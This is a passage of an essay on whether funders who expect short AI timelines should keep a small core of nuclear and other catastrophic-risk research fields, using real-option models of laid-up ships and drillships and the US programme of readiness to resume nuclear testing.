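# Keeping a small core of people, data and relationships in catastrophic-risk fields as a hedge against long AI timelines

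## The choice between closing a field and keeping a small core of it

Small fields of researchers, analysts and former officials work on nuclear war, pandemics and a few other dangers that could kill a large share of humanity. Governments fund much of this work. Private foundations fund unofficial talks between specialists from rival states and a good part of the independent research, and a foundation can withdraw within a budget cycle or two. During the 2020s, some funders and researchers concluded that AI would soon be a greater danger than the others. They expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within a few years, and they argued that money and talent should move to AI risk. An "AI timeline" is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, and a timeline is called short when that date is near.

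A foundation that has long funded nuclear policy and now believes AI timelines are short has three choices. It can zero the field out, ending all funding so that nothing organised remains. It can keep the whole field, because the warheads still exist. Or it can keep a core: a small group of people, with their data and working relationships, from which someone could later rebuild. The funder pays a holding cost each year to keep the core. In return, it hopes for a lower restart cost (the one-off expense of bringing the field back to full size) and a shorter restart time (the wait between deciding to rebuild and the field working at the required level). Economists would call this a real option, meaning a right but not a duty to take some practical step later, and they have ways to price it.

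Some donors may already have made this choice. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* appeared in July 2025 on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation. A commenter wrote that funding for existential risks other than AI had "fallen dramatically", while money for global poverty and animal welfare had held steady. A reply on behalf of the essay deferred to the commenter. This is an impression from inside one community of donors, and the commenter gave no figures.

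### Why the date matters

The case for closing a field is that little of the risk it addresses may fall before transformative AI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year. The chance is then about 1% over two years and about 11% over twenty-four. At the end of 2026, a funder who expects transformative AI in two years therefore expects less than a tenth as much nuclear risk before it arrives as a funder who expects it in 2050. Analysts have used this kind of cut-off. In the discussion *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects*, a commenter explained that their comparison of AI work with research on alternate foods (ways to feed people after a nuclear war) looked only about 20 years ahead, partly because AI might have ended the period of danger by then.

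The sum depends on two assumptions. The first, that the years are independent of each other, is harmless enough for a rough figure. The second, that nuclear war stops mattering once AI arrives, or at least that nothing anyone did beforehand still affects it, seems much shakier. Many borders, churches and armies survived the Industrial Revolution, and nuclear arsenals might survive the transition to AI. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* adds that this transition could be "protracted and patchy" even if it starts soon.

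Short timelines also weaken the case for some work in a field more than for other work. Another commenter on that essay pointed out that an insecticide-treated bed net lasts only about three years, so its value hardly depends on what AI does later. Some nuclear and pandemic work is similar. An analyst who briefs officials during a crisis, or a laboratory that sequences this winter's virus, has done most of the good by the end of the year. Doctoral programmes, new methods for verifying treaties, and meetings where American and Russian specialists slowly learn to talk frankly take far longer to produce benefits. The natural response to short timelines is to cut the work whose benefits come late, which means keeping the briefings and dropping the training and meetings. But a field renews itself through training and meetings, so these cuts tend to start with the work needed to form a core.

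If a field is closed and AI comes late, the world will still need the field for decades, and anyone who wants to rebuild it will have to find people who have since built careers elsewhere. The choice therefore depends heavily on when AI arrives, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observed that researchers had put a great deal of effort into estimating that date and apparently much less into what it implies for existential risk.

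### How far the forecasters disagree

Some of the shortest timelines in print at the end of 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have happened) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

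On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" likely to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human team without AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35–65%. The main reason for this sudden shift was a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even in Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November had been less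 than 4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the date about a generation later. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling by 2039 and three quarters by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier prediction questions, said 2047. The condition matters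 to a funder because it lowers the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 from 50% to roughly 40%, though this estimate multiplies two separate medians.

The two groups are forecasting slightly different things. The institute adds a ceiling on cost and asks when a panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which could be later than the arrival itself. But the AI Futures forecasters give a far earlier date for AI that can automate all white-collar work, which requires at least as much skill as the institute's AGI. The timing of the survey probably explains more of the gap, since the survey's respondents answered half a year before METR's report, and the rest looks like real disagreement.

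Forecasts can still vary widely with the wording of the question. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the latest round. In December 2024, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the two dates are 56 years apart. They analysed answers from 1,580 respondents, with a response rate of about 10%, and think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

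Funders face conflicting evidence about AI timelines. Recent experience counts against the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The writer Ramez Naam offers evidence for slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, he compared benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research work. He found that the systems there succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of roughly 16 and 9 minutes, whereas extrapolation from benchmarks implies tasks more than thirty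 times as long. His figures concern present ability, and steady doubling would close the gap in a few years, but he also finds that the gap is widening. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviewed five kinds of expert forecast and judged none of them especially reliable.

Funders should worry as much about how quickly these forecasts change as about how widely they differ. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group's posts show that most of this shift happened in under three months, which is less time than a student takes to settle on a thesis topic. Forecasts can also move back, and a funder who closes a field because of November's median cannot reopen it if the median is later again the following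 year. Zvi concludes that a plan should work if the decisive events come in 2027 and should also have a fallback if they do not. Winter and Bullock make a similar argument in *Radical Optionality*, which says that governments take so long to build the capacity to regulate AI that waiting for certainty may leave them too little time.

### Hot, warm and cold bases

Defence planners have long faced this problem, since a government may have no use for a particular shell factory or design office this year but may need it badly in a war. They classify the ways of keeping such capacity as hot, warm or cold. A hot base is a production line or team in regular operation. A warm base stays staffed and works at a low level so that it can expand quickly. A cold base is stored plant, tools or records, with no working staff.

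A warm base can shrink only to its minimum sustaining rate, the lowest output at which a production line stays viable. Below that rate, skilled workers leave and suppliers turn to other customers, so a small further saving can mean losing the whole line. The United States government sometimes pays to keep a producer above it. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Industrial Capabilities Program (ICP)* (2011), agency staff study weak points in the industrial base and look for the most cost-effective remedy, which may be a contract that maintains a capability the armed services would need in wartime. The buyer depends largely on the manufacturer to say what the minimum rate is, and has limited means of checking. A foundation funding research has the same problem when it asks nuclear specialists how many of them the world must keep.

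A research field probably needs a minimum number of people, with enough work to do, to keep training newcomers and checking each other's work. When the US Navy faced years with no new submarine to design, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, compared keeping surplus designers on the payroll with letting the workforce erode and rebuilding it later. They warned that surplus designers need work that maintains their skills, not just salaries, and that even a mixture of upgrades and designs that may never be built might fall short of work on a real new class.

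A cheaper option is a reserve corps of trained people who hold other jobs and whom an organisation can call up when it needs them. To be of much use, the corps needs a roster, some practice and employers willing to release people. Specialists who change fields because they expect short timelines could supply members at no extra cost, since a nuclear analyst who moves to AI policy still knows about warheads. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the related point that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that could take up other problems if AI comes late. General research ability does transfer, but knowledge of one country's early-warning system goes stale, and an analyst with a new career may not want to come back.

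### People, data and relationships

A core has to preserve people, data and relationships, which are lost in different ways. People go first, since specialists on short grants find other work within months of a cut. Those with secure posts stay and age, but they stop taking students because they have no jobs to offer them. A list of the field's researchers can therefore look healthy for years after the field last trained anyone.

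Data decay less noticeably. Someone stops paying for a server, a file format falls out of use, or the only person who knows why three years of readings are missing takes another job. Even if the files survive, a newcomer may not be able to use them.

Working relationships are between particular people. An official takes a call from an analyst who gave sound advice last time, and a Chinese virologist shares a sample with a colleague of fifteen years. When either person retires or changes jobs, their successor has to build trust from the start, and a larger grant does little to speed that up.

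Much of what people in a field know is tacit knowledge, which they can use and can teach by working beside someone, but cannot fully write down. When the last person who has it leaves, the field loses it, however good the archive is.

The cheapest ways of preserving a field save the least of it. Cold storage keeps the files but not the people who can read them. A reserve corps keeps some of the skill and perhaps a few of the relationships, for as long as its members stay in practice. Only a warm base has a good chance of keeping people, data and relationships together, and it costs the most per year. A funder who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive therefore has to judge when a core is worth its holding cost, given the odds that AI comes late and the money and years a restart would then take, and how small the core can be and still rebuild the field.

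## How option value is calculated: laid-up oil tankers

Suppose a funder cuts a field back to a core that costs $5m a year, and expects to know after five years whether AI timelines are long. If they turn out to be short, the funder closes the core and has lost $25m. If they turn out to be long, the funder rebuilds the field. Rebuilding takes three years and $20m with the core, or eight years and $60m without it. The full field is worth $15m a year after running costs. These figures are invented and undiscounted. The example also assumes that the money does more good elsewhere during the five years, since otherwise the funder should keep the whole field.

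Under long timelines, the core saves $40m in restart costs. It also brings the full field back five years earlier, which at $15m a year is worth another $75m, for a total saving of $115m. The core costs $25m whether timelines are long or short, so it is worth funding if the probability of long timelines is above 25/115, or about 22%. A funder whose median date for AGI is 2050 would put the probability well above that threshold. A funder who puts it at 10% should close the field.

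Now let rebuilding from nothing take four years and $30m. The core then saves $10m and one year of the field's work, $25m in all, which is exactly what it costs. It never pays unless long timelines are certain, and even then it only breaks even. The general rule is:

break-even probability = (yearly holding cost × years of waiting) ÷ (restart cost saved + years saved × yearly value of the field)

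| Change to the example | Saving under long timelines | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $115m | 22% |
| The wait lasts ten years instead of five | $115m | 43% |
| The full field is worth $5m a year instead of $15m | $65m | 38% |
| Rebuilding from nothing takes five years instead of eight | $70m | 36% |
| Rebuilding from nothing costs $30m instead of $60m | $85m | 29% |
| Rebuilding from nothing takes four years and costs $30m | $25m | 100% |

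The break-even probability depends most on the total holding cost and the time it takes to rebuild from nothing. A 10% change in either moves it by about a tenth of its value. The same change in the $60m restart cost moves it by about half as much, and a 10% change in the $20m cost of rebuilding from a core barely moves it. Funders can find the holding cost in a budget, but the time to rebuild from nothing is much harder to estimate, because the only evidence comes from past closures and revivals.

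If the core's people produce $2m worth of briefings and analysis a year, the net holding cost is $3m and the break-even probability falls from 22% to 13%. Discounting raises the break-even probability, because the funder pays for the core now and gets the benefit later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, it rises from 22% to about 29%, if the whole restart cost falls due when the funder decides to rebuild.

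The $115m saving assumes that the need lasts at least twelve years after the decision. If it lasts only ten, rebuilding from nothing would not be worthwhile, because it would cost $60m and provide two years of use, worth $30m. With a core, the funder gets seven years of use, worth $105m, for $20m. The core's advantage is then $85m, and the break-even probability is 29%. If the need lasts six years, the advantage shrinks to $25m and the core can at best break even. Timelines must therefore be long enough for the rebuilt field to be useful, which is a stronger condition than AI arriving later than the funder feared.

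### Two thresholds for one ship

A shipowner whose tanker no longer covers its running costs faces much the same choice, but has better data. The owner can lay up the ship, which means anchoring it, discharging some or all of the crew, spending a little on upkeep and waiting for freight rates to recover. The economist Jan Mossin published a model of this decision in 1968, and Paxson works through it with a spreadsheet in *Nordic Nugget* (2016).

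Mossin's ship costs 25 units a period to run and 5 a period to maintain when idle. Bringing it back into service costs a further 288, once. Revenue moves up or down by one unit each period with equal odds, between a floor of 10 and a ceiling of 50. Laying the ship up saves 20 a period, so if switching were free the owner would lay up whenever revenue fell below 20 and sail whenever it rose above. Because switching costs 288, the owner does best to keep sailing until revenue falls to 14, and then to keep the ship idle until revenue reaches 26. The formula is short:

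thresholds = (running cost − idle upkeep) ± cube root of (¾ × switching cost)

Three quarters of 288 is 216, and its cube root is 6. Because of the cube root, even a modest switching cost opens a wide gap between the thresholds. If the cost falls by five sixths, to 48, the thresholds are 16.7 and 23.3, still more than half as far apart as before. If the variance of revenue doubles instead, they spread to about 10.5 and 29.5.

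Over an average lay-up of 252 periods, the shipowner in Mossin's model spends 1,260 on upkeep, more than four times the 288 it costs to reactivate the ship. Paxson calculates that free reactivation would raise the owner's average profit from 5.90 to 6.34 a period, while free upkeep would raise it to 7.49. A funder facing a long wait should likewise worry about the core's annual budget before the monetary cost of restarting.

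Later models added the decisions to build and to abandon. *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments* (Brennan and Schwartz, 1985) models a mine whose owner can open, close, reopen or abandon it as the metal's price changes. *An application of natural resource evaluation using a simulation-dynamic programming approach* (Castillo-Ramiré) later valued the 1985 paper's copper mine by a different numerical method and got very similar results. *Entry and Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) describes an idle firm and an active firm as call options on each other. A call option is a right to buy at a set price. The idle firm can pay the entry cost to start operating, and the active firm can pay to exit.

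### The four thresholds

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck combined these elements in a model of oil tankers in chapter 7 of their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, by Martin and Brandão, applies the same model to large drillships, which drill for oil in deep water. Its figures describe the market at the end of 2018, four years after the oil price crashed.

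The model has one uncertain quantity, the ship's yearly revenue P, which drifts at random in percentage terms (a geometric Brownian motion, with volatility σ). The rest are constants:

| Symbol | Meaning | Drillship |
|---|---|---|
| I | Cost of a new ship | $346.5m |
| C | Yearly running cost | $45.6m |
| M | Yearly upkeep when laid up | $5.5m |
| E_M | One-off cost of laying up | $2m |
| R | One-off cost of reactivating | $60m |
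| E_S | Cost of scrapping a laid-up ship (negative, because scrap sells) | −$30.7m |
| σ | Volatility of revenue | 36% a year |
| r, δ | Discount rate, and the yield on owning the revenue stream | 5% each |

The owner can be in one of three positions, and each has a value that depends on P. An owner with no ship holds only the right to build one, worth F. A working ship is worth V, and a laid-up ship is worth V_m. The equations have these solutions:

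F = A₁P^β₁

V = P/δ − C/r + B₂P^β₂

V_m = −M/r + D₁P^β₁ + D₂P^β₂

In the middle line, P/δ − C/r is what the ship would be worth if the owner had to run it for ever, and the last term is the value of being able to lay it up. In the bottom line, −M/r is the cost of upkeep for ever, the D₁ term is the value of being able to reactivate the ship, and the D₂ term is the value of being able to scrap it. The exponents β₁ and β₂ follow from r, δ and σ. Because β₁ is above 1 and β₂ is below 0, the rights to build and reactivate are worth more when revenue is high, and the rights to lay up and scrap are worth more when it is low.

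Two conditions fix each threshold. Value matching requires that switching there leaves the owner no better or worse off, after paying the switching cost. Smooth pasting requires that the two value curves also have the same slope at that point. If the slopes differed, the owner could gain by switching slightly earlier or later. Four thresholds with two conditions each give eight equations, which determine the thresholds and the constants A₁, B₂, D₁ and D₂. The equations have no closed-form solution, so Martin and Brandão solve them by computer.

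| Owner's move | Value-matching condition | Threshold for the drillship |
|---|---|---|
| Build, when P rises to P_H | F = V − I | $384,065 a day |
| Reactivate, when P rises to P_R | V_m = V − R | $202,802 a day |
| Lay up, when P falls to P_M | V = V_m − E_M | $69,025 a day |
| Scrap, when P falls to P_L | V_m = F − E_S | $61,233 a day |

A drillship earned about $113,750 a day at the time and cost $125,000 a day to run. Martin and Brandão conclude that owners should keep drillships laid up at this rate, which is right for ships that are already idle, because the rate is far below the $202,802 that would justify reactivation. But it is also well above $69,025, the rate below which a working drillship should be laid up, so the owner of a working drillship should keep running it at a loss. Owners with identical ships and the same forecast should therefore make different decisions depending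 on whether their ships are already laid up.

By the same estimates, a laid-up drillship is worth $341m. An owner who scraps it gets about $30m from the breaker's yard and keeps the right to build a new one, which is worth $287m, so scrapping loses roughly $25m. Closing a research field is similar, because anyone can still found it again at full cost. The value of a core is therefore only what it saves on a restart, which is why the two-stage example compared two ways of rebuilding instead of counting everything the field might one day do.

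### Why uncertainty makes waiting worth more

Dixit called this dependence on the past hysteresis, a term for an effect that outlasts its cause. For example, a laid-up drillship might cost $60m to reactivate and then $110,000 a day more to run than to leave idle. If the market rate climbs to $120,000 a day, running the ship would earn the owner $10,000 a day more than leaving it idle, but at that margin it would take more than sixteen years to earn back the $60m. The rate could fall next month, and the $60m would be lost. By waiting, the owner gives up $10,000 a day but can still reactivate the ship if the rate keeps rising.

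More uncertainty strengthens this reasoning because it makes large rises and large falls more likely, and an owner who waits can profit from the rises while avoiding the falls. It also makes sense to wait before laying up a tanker. Laying up costs only $2m, but reactivating costs $60m, so the owner has reason to bear losses for a while in case the market recovers. Martin and Brandão find that raising volatility from 15% to 40% lowers the threshold for laying up from $31m to $25m a year and raises the threshold for reactivating from $57m to $77m. Dixit found that the effect was significant even when switching costs were small.

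For a funder, this means that a field can be worth keeping even when it would not be worth founding. It is also a reason not to close a field because of a single forecast. However, this advice may not apply to research. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a firm whose research might or might not produce an innovation and whose market was also uncertain. As in Dixit's model, the firm was slow to start, but it could be quick to stop, sometimes abandoning a project that still had positive expected profits. Weeds studied commercial research aimed at a product, which is quite different from monitoring nuclear arsenals, but her result makes it unsafe to assume that hysteresis always favours continuing.

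Lay-up can also be pointless. If the threshold for scrapping is higher than the one for laying up, a falling market reaches the scrapping point first and the owner should never mothball the ship at all. For the drillship this happens in several ways:

- Upkeep rises above about $7m a year, from $5.5m.
- Reactivation costs more than about $85m, instead of $60m.
- Getting rid of the ship brings in about $55m, instead of just under $30m.
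- Volatility falls below roughly 30%, so that a recovery strong enough to justify reactivation becomes too unlikely.

These margins are narrow. An increase in upkeep of less than 30% is enough to make a sensible lay-up a waste of money. Each margin has a counterpart in a research field. A core can be too expensive to hold, or so thin that rebuilding from it costs nearly as much as starting again. The scrap value of a field is the good its specialists would do elsewhere, so the case for releasing nuclear analysts gets stronger the more useful they would be in AI policy. A funder who is almost sure when transformative AI will arrive has little reason to pay for a hedge.

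Martin and Brandão model only cold stacking, the shipping equivalent of a cold base. In December 2018, owners had laid up 52 of the 109 drillships in the fleet, and 34 of those were warm-stacked, with a reduced crew on board. Owners usually prefer warm stacking for short waits. A core of working researchers is much closer to a warm-stacked ship than to a cold-stacked one, so a funder can't use the published thresholds to decide how much to pay for it. Martin and Brandão leave warm stacking for others to model.

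### The value of learning before deciding

Environmental economists have a related idea called quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that a developer could build on now or later. Building destroys the wilderness for good, while waiting keeps both choices open, and people may learn over time what the wilderness is worth. A decision-maker who ignores that prospect will undervalue preservation, and the quasi-option value is the amount they leave out. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn.

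Quasi-option value is easily confused with the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's book. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two are related, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) gives the precise relation. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has preserved the asset, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of preserving it, given that learning will happen.

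In the two-stage example, suppose that the probability of long timelines is 30% and that long timelines mean the field is needed for fifteen more years after the decision. Rebuilding from a core then costs $20m and gives twelve years of use, for a net gain of $160m, while rebuilding from nothing costs $60m and gives seven years, for a net gain of $45m.

A funder who keeps the core, waits for the evidence and rebuilds only if timelines are long has an expected gain of 0.3 × $160m − $25m = $23m. If the same funder had to commit today to rebuilding in five years, there would be a 70% chance of wasting $20m on an unneeded field. That would reduce the expected gain to $9m, and the $14m difference is the quasi-option value.

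But a funder who closes the field can also see what has happened in five years and pay the higher price to rebuild. That option is worth 0.3 × $45m = $13.5m, so the net value of keeping the core is $23m − $13.5m, or $9.5m. Using the $14m instead would overstate the core's value by nearly half. Learning also changes the decision less than the theory might suggest. Suppose a funder ignored it and chose between closing the field for good and keeping a core, then rebuilding whatever happened. That funder would want a 25% chance of long timelines before paying for a core, instead of 22%.

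These calculations assume that by 2031 the evidence will settle whether timelines are long, but it may not. If forecasters still disagree then as much as they do now, the funder will have spent $25m and will have to decide whether to spend another $25m. The money already spent should not affect the new decision, and the break-even probability is again 22%. A funder could decide to continue several times in a row, each time for reasons that look sound, and end up paying for a core for decades.

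### How a research field differs from a laid-up ship

The ship models assume that a ship starts earning again as soon as the owner pays to reactivate it. A research field takes time to rebuild, and in the two-stage example time accounts for $75m of the $115m saving. This delay weakens the advice to wait for strong evidence before reactivating. If rebuilding takes three years, a funder who waits until the need is obvious will have nothing to offer for the first three years. Uncertainty usually favours waiting, but with long lags it can favour starting early, provided the funder can drop the project before finishing it. In a sudden emergency such as a pandemic, even three years is too slow, and the core would have to do the urgent work itself.

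A research core also deteriorates in ways that the drillship model doesn't include. In that model, $15,000 a day of upkeep keeps the ship in a steady condition, and reactivation costs $60m whether the ship has been idle for one year or fifteen. Researchers without enough real work lose their skills, and some retire. Suppose that after ten years the core has decayed enough that rebuilding from it takes five years instead of three. The saving falls to $85m, the holding cost has reached $50m, and the break-even probability is 59%, compared with 43% without decay. A core that recruits and trains its own replacements decays less but costs more, and the option models don't estimate how many people that takes.

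Martin and Brandão estimated volatility (σ) from monthly drillship rates between 2011 and 2018. Nobody trades the need for nuclear policy research, so a funder has no price history from which to calculate σ and can't achieve most of the formal model's precision. A funder can still put plain probabilities and rough values into something like the two-stage example, and check whether the answer holds when the guesses change. The weakest guess is probably the $15m a year, which represents a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. Two careful people could differ on it by a factor of ten.

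Shipowners keep what their ships earn, but the benefits of a research field go to everyone, so each funder has some reason to hope that another will pay for the core. Dixit and Pindyck's model leaves this out because it gives a single owner the sole right to invest. It also leaves out what happens when everyone lays up at once. Paxson points out that Mossin ignored the effect of mass lay-ups on freight rates, as most later models do. That effect helps shipowners who keep operating, since rates rise when fewer ships are working. But when several funders leave a research field together, the effect is harmful, because specialists who lose one grant cannot find another in the same field. A funder who assumes the others will stay is therefore likely to underestimate the restart cost.

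The most serious difference is that the recovery may never come. In Mossin's model, revenue moves between a floor and a ceiling, so good years always return and every laid-up ship eventually sails. The drillship owners had no such guarantee. Average rates for large drillships fell from about $620,000 a day at the end of 2012 to $200,000 at the end of 2016. Martin and Brandão estimate a downward drift of about 14% a year, but because they set r and δ equal, their pricing equations contain no trend. Including the decline would make reactivation less likely and lay-up less valuable. Muehlenbachs (2014), writing about oil wells and other industrial sites that are expensive to shut down properly, notes that temporary closure has value if the site might restart, but can also last indefinitely. An owner may prefer this, because calling a closure temporary postpones the cleanup bill.

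A funder could keep a core for a similar reason, to avoid telling its grantees that the field is finished. The option can also expire suddenly. Freight rates move a little every day, which gives a shipowner time to respond, whereas transformative AI might arrive within a year or two of the first convincing signs. If it ends the risk that the field addresses, any further spending on the core is wasted. Otherwise, the world may need the field sooner than anyone planned to rebuild it. It would help if the funder wrote down, when setting up the core, what evidence would lead it to rebuild the field and what would lead it to stop paying for the core.

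## Readiness to resume nuclear testing in the United States

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992, after more than a thousand since 1945. Congress then imposed a moratorium, which President Bill Clinton extended in July 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests*, he conceded that more tests could make the weapons somewhat safer and more reliable, but he thought this was not worth it because other countries would start testing again.

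Clinton also kept the option to resume testing. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-15*, dated 3 November 1993, required the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's warheads, to be able to carry out an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order. Military planners wanted this kind of guarantee because of 1961, when, according to Steeves (2020) in *Ready, Set, Getting to Go*, the Soviet Union abruptly ended a testing moratorium and carried out 57 tests in three months while the United States struggled to respond. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then made their support for future test-ban treaties depend on the country's ability to resume testing.

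The directive sets a restart time and leaves the department to work out what core it needs to meet it. A funder could likewise decide the longest it could wait for a research field to restart, then keep only what would take longer than that to replace.

### What the department keeps and what it lets go

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the agency within the Department of Energy that runs the nuclear weapons programme. The department's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011), a report to Congress, describes how the NNSA maintained its readiness to resume nuclear testing.

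Most of the skills needed for nuclear testing come from other work. NNSA looks after the warheads without exploding them, through a programme of experiments and computer modelling called stockpile stewardship. In its subcritical experiments, teams compress plutonium with explosives in tunnels under the Nevada site, stopping short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. These experiments need similar specialists and teamwork to a nuclear test, and NNSA carried out 26 of them between 1997 and 2011. NNSA runs them mainly for data on plutonium, so the practice they give in testing costs little extra. The core in the two-stage example similarly cut its net holding cost by producing useful briefings while it waited.

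NNSA stores test equipment that has no other use. This includes special data cable that nobody makes any more, and the department judged the remaining stock enough for one test. One camera, built to inspect unusually wide shafts, was on loan to a museum in Las Vegas, which had agreed to return it if needed.

NNSA stopped maintaining some ordinary assets, such as roads, trailers and crew quarters, in the early 1990s because it expected to be able to replace them within the 24 to 36 months set for restarting tests. Its rule was to maintain a capability purely for readiness only if no other programme used it and nobody could rebuild it in time. A shorter restart time would therefore require NNSA to keep a larger core, because it would have less time to rebuild.

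The National Nuclear Security Administration counted on retirees for knowledge its own staff had lost. Its approach to readiness combines ongoing work in the tunnels with idle equipment kept in storage yards.

### How the restart time slipped

In the first years after 1992, the department was confident it could test within 24 to 36 months, because the people and equipment were still in place. As staff left, reviewers concluded that even a technically simple test would more likely take 36 months than 24, and that testing within 36 months would become harder.

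From 2003, Congress paid NNSA to reverse the decline. Staff updated test plans and safety analyses, replaced expired components, and restored old measuring instruments and the skills to use them. By fiscal 2006, in the department's judgement, NNSA had regained "a solid 24-month readiness capability". Three years of spending had apparently shortened the restart time by as much as a year. The 2011 report does not give yearly figures for the readiness budget, so the cost of this improvement cannot be calculated from it.

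The readiness budget peaked in fiscal 2006 and then fell. By fiscal 2010 the separate budget line had gone, and many activities that served only readiness ended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), NNSA still pays for readiness through other programmes, such as the one for stockpile research, technology and engineering. Its fiscal 2026 request for that programme was $4.2bn, $1.1bn more than the year before, but the total does not show how much supports readiness. Funding a core this way makes it harder for budget cutters to find, but also makes it harder to notice when the core has shrunk too far.

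NNSA now gets less of the practice it relies on. It carried out 26 subcritical experiments in roughly fourteen years but only eight in the next fourteen, bringing the total to 34 by August 2025. In 2023, officials said they would raise the rate to three a year by the end of the decade. The increase probably depends on new underground facilities in Nevada. Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary Stresses Importance Of NNSS And Non-Explosive Tests* reports that Representative Susie Lee challenged Energy Secretary Chris Wright in April 2026 over unstable funding for these facilities.

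The stored equipment has aged too. In late 2010, the manufacturer inspected the site's special cranes and found them in good overall condition. Ten years later, Steeves wrote that the large crane had gone for salvage and that cable had been baking in the desert for almost thirty years. In *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*, Kimball (2024) reports seeing weather-worn equipment in an outdoor yard, and no large cranes, on a visit in November 2023. Their agreement is fairly good evidence because Steeves is an Air Force officer who wants better readiness, while Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing. Losing the cranes may not matter much, since the department knew in 2011 that other cranes could lift the weight, although nobody had certified them for nuclear work.

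### The people on the list

In Appendix B of its 2011 report, the department listed 411 key or critical positions that it would need to fill for a test. Of these, 59 had nobody assigned.

| Employer | Positions | Vacant |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Technologies, the contractor running the Nevada site | 181 | 26 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 69 | 9 |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 54 | 0 |
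| Sandia National Laboratories | 39 | 4 |
| Desert Research Institute | 29 | 17 |
| NNSA's Nevada office | 25 | 0 |
| Weather and security staff | 14 | 3 |
| Total | 411 | 59 |

The 14% vacancy rate was based on an outdated list. The positions were last formally reviewed in August 2006, and the Los Alamos figures dated from fiscal 2003. The Los Alamos vacancies were identified because the people assigned to those posts no longer appeared in the laboratory's staff directory. The contractor's only project manager post was vacant. Sixteen of the Desert Research Institute's vacancies were for radiation monitors, but the institute had arranged to borrow people from another federal centre.

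The contractor had filled 155 positions with only 128 employees, because someone with long experience of testing could qualify for more than one. This saves money, but when one of those people retires, two positions may fall vacant at once. The department had no funded programme to train replacements for key staff.

In 1997, the department's Nevada office set up a Retiree Corps to help fill the gap with former employees who could advise, train and mentor. The corps had about 74 members in 2011, and at least a fifth of its present and former members had worked on readiness. The department already had doubts about the corps by then, because members' health was declining, much of their expertise concerned obsolete technology, and they did not know the current nuclear safety rules. Someone who was 30 at the time of the last test, in 1992, turned 64 in 2026. A reserve that recruits only people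 who have done the job cannot replace its members once the job has stopped.

According to Steeves, about 4,000 people at Los Alamos contributed to the programme at the peak of testing, and another 7,000 worked at the Nevada site. The 411 positions were about 4% of that total. These were the positions that needed particular knowledge, and the laboratories employed thousands of other physicists, engineers and technicians who could do the rest. A small research field funded by foundations usually has no parent organisation of that kind, so the figure does not show that such a field could keep 4% of its people and recover.

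### Six months or five years

How soon the United States could test depends on what it wants from the test. In March 2010, a task force advising US Strategic Command, which included the directors of all three weapons laboratories, gave separate estimates:

| Purpose of the test | Restart time |
|---|---|
| A very simple test for political purposes | 6–10 months |
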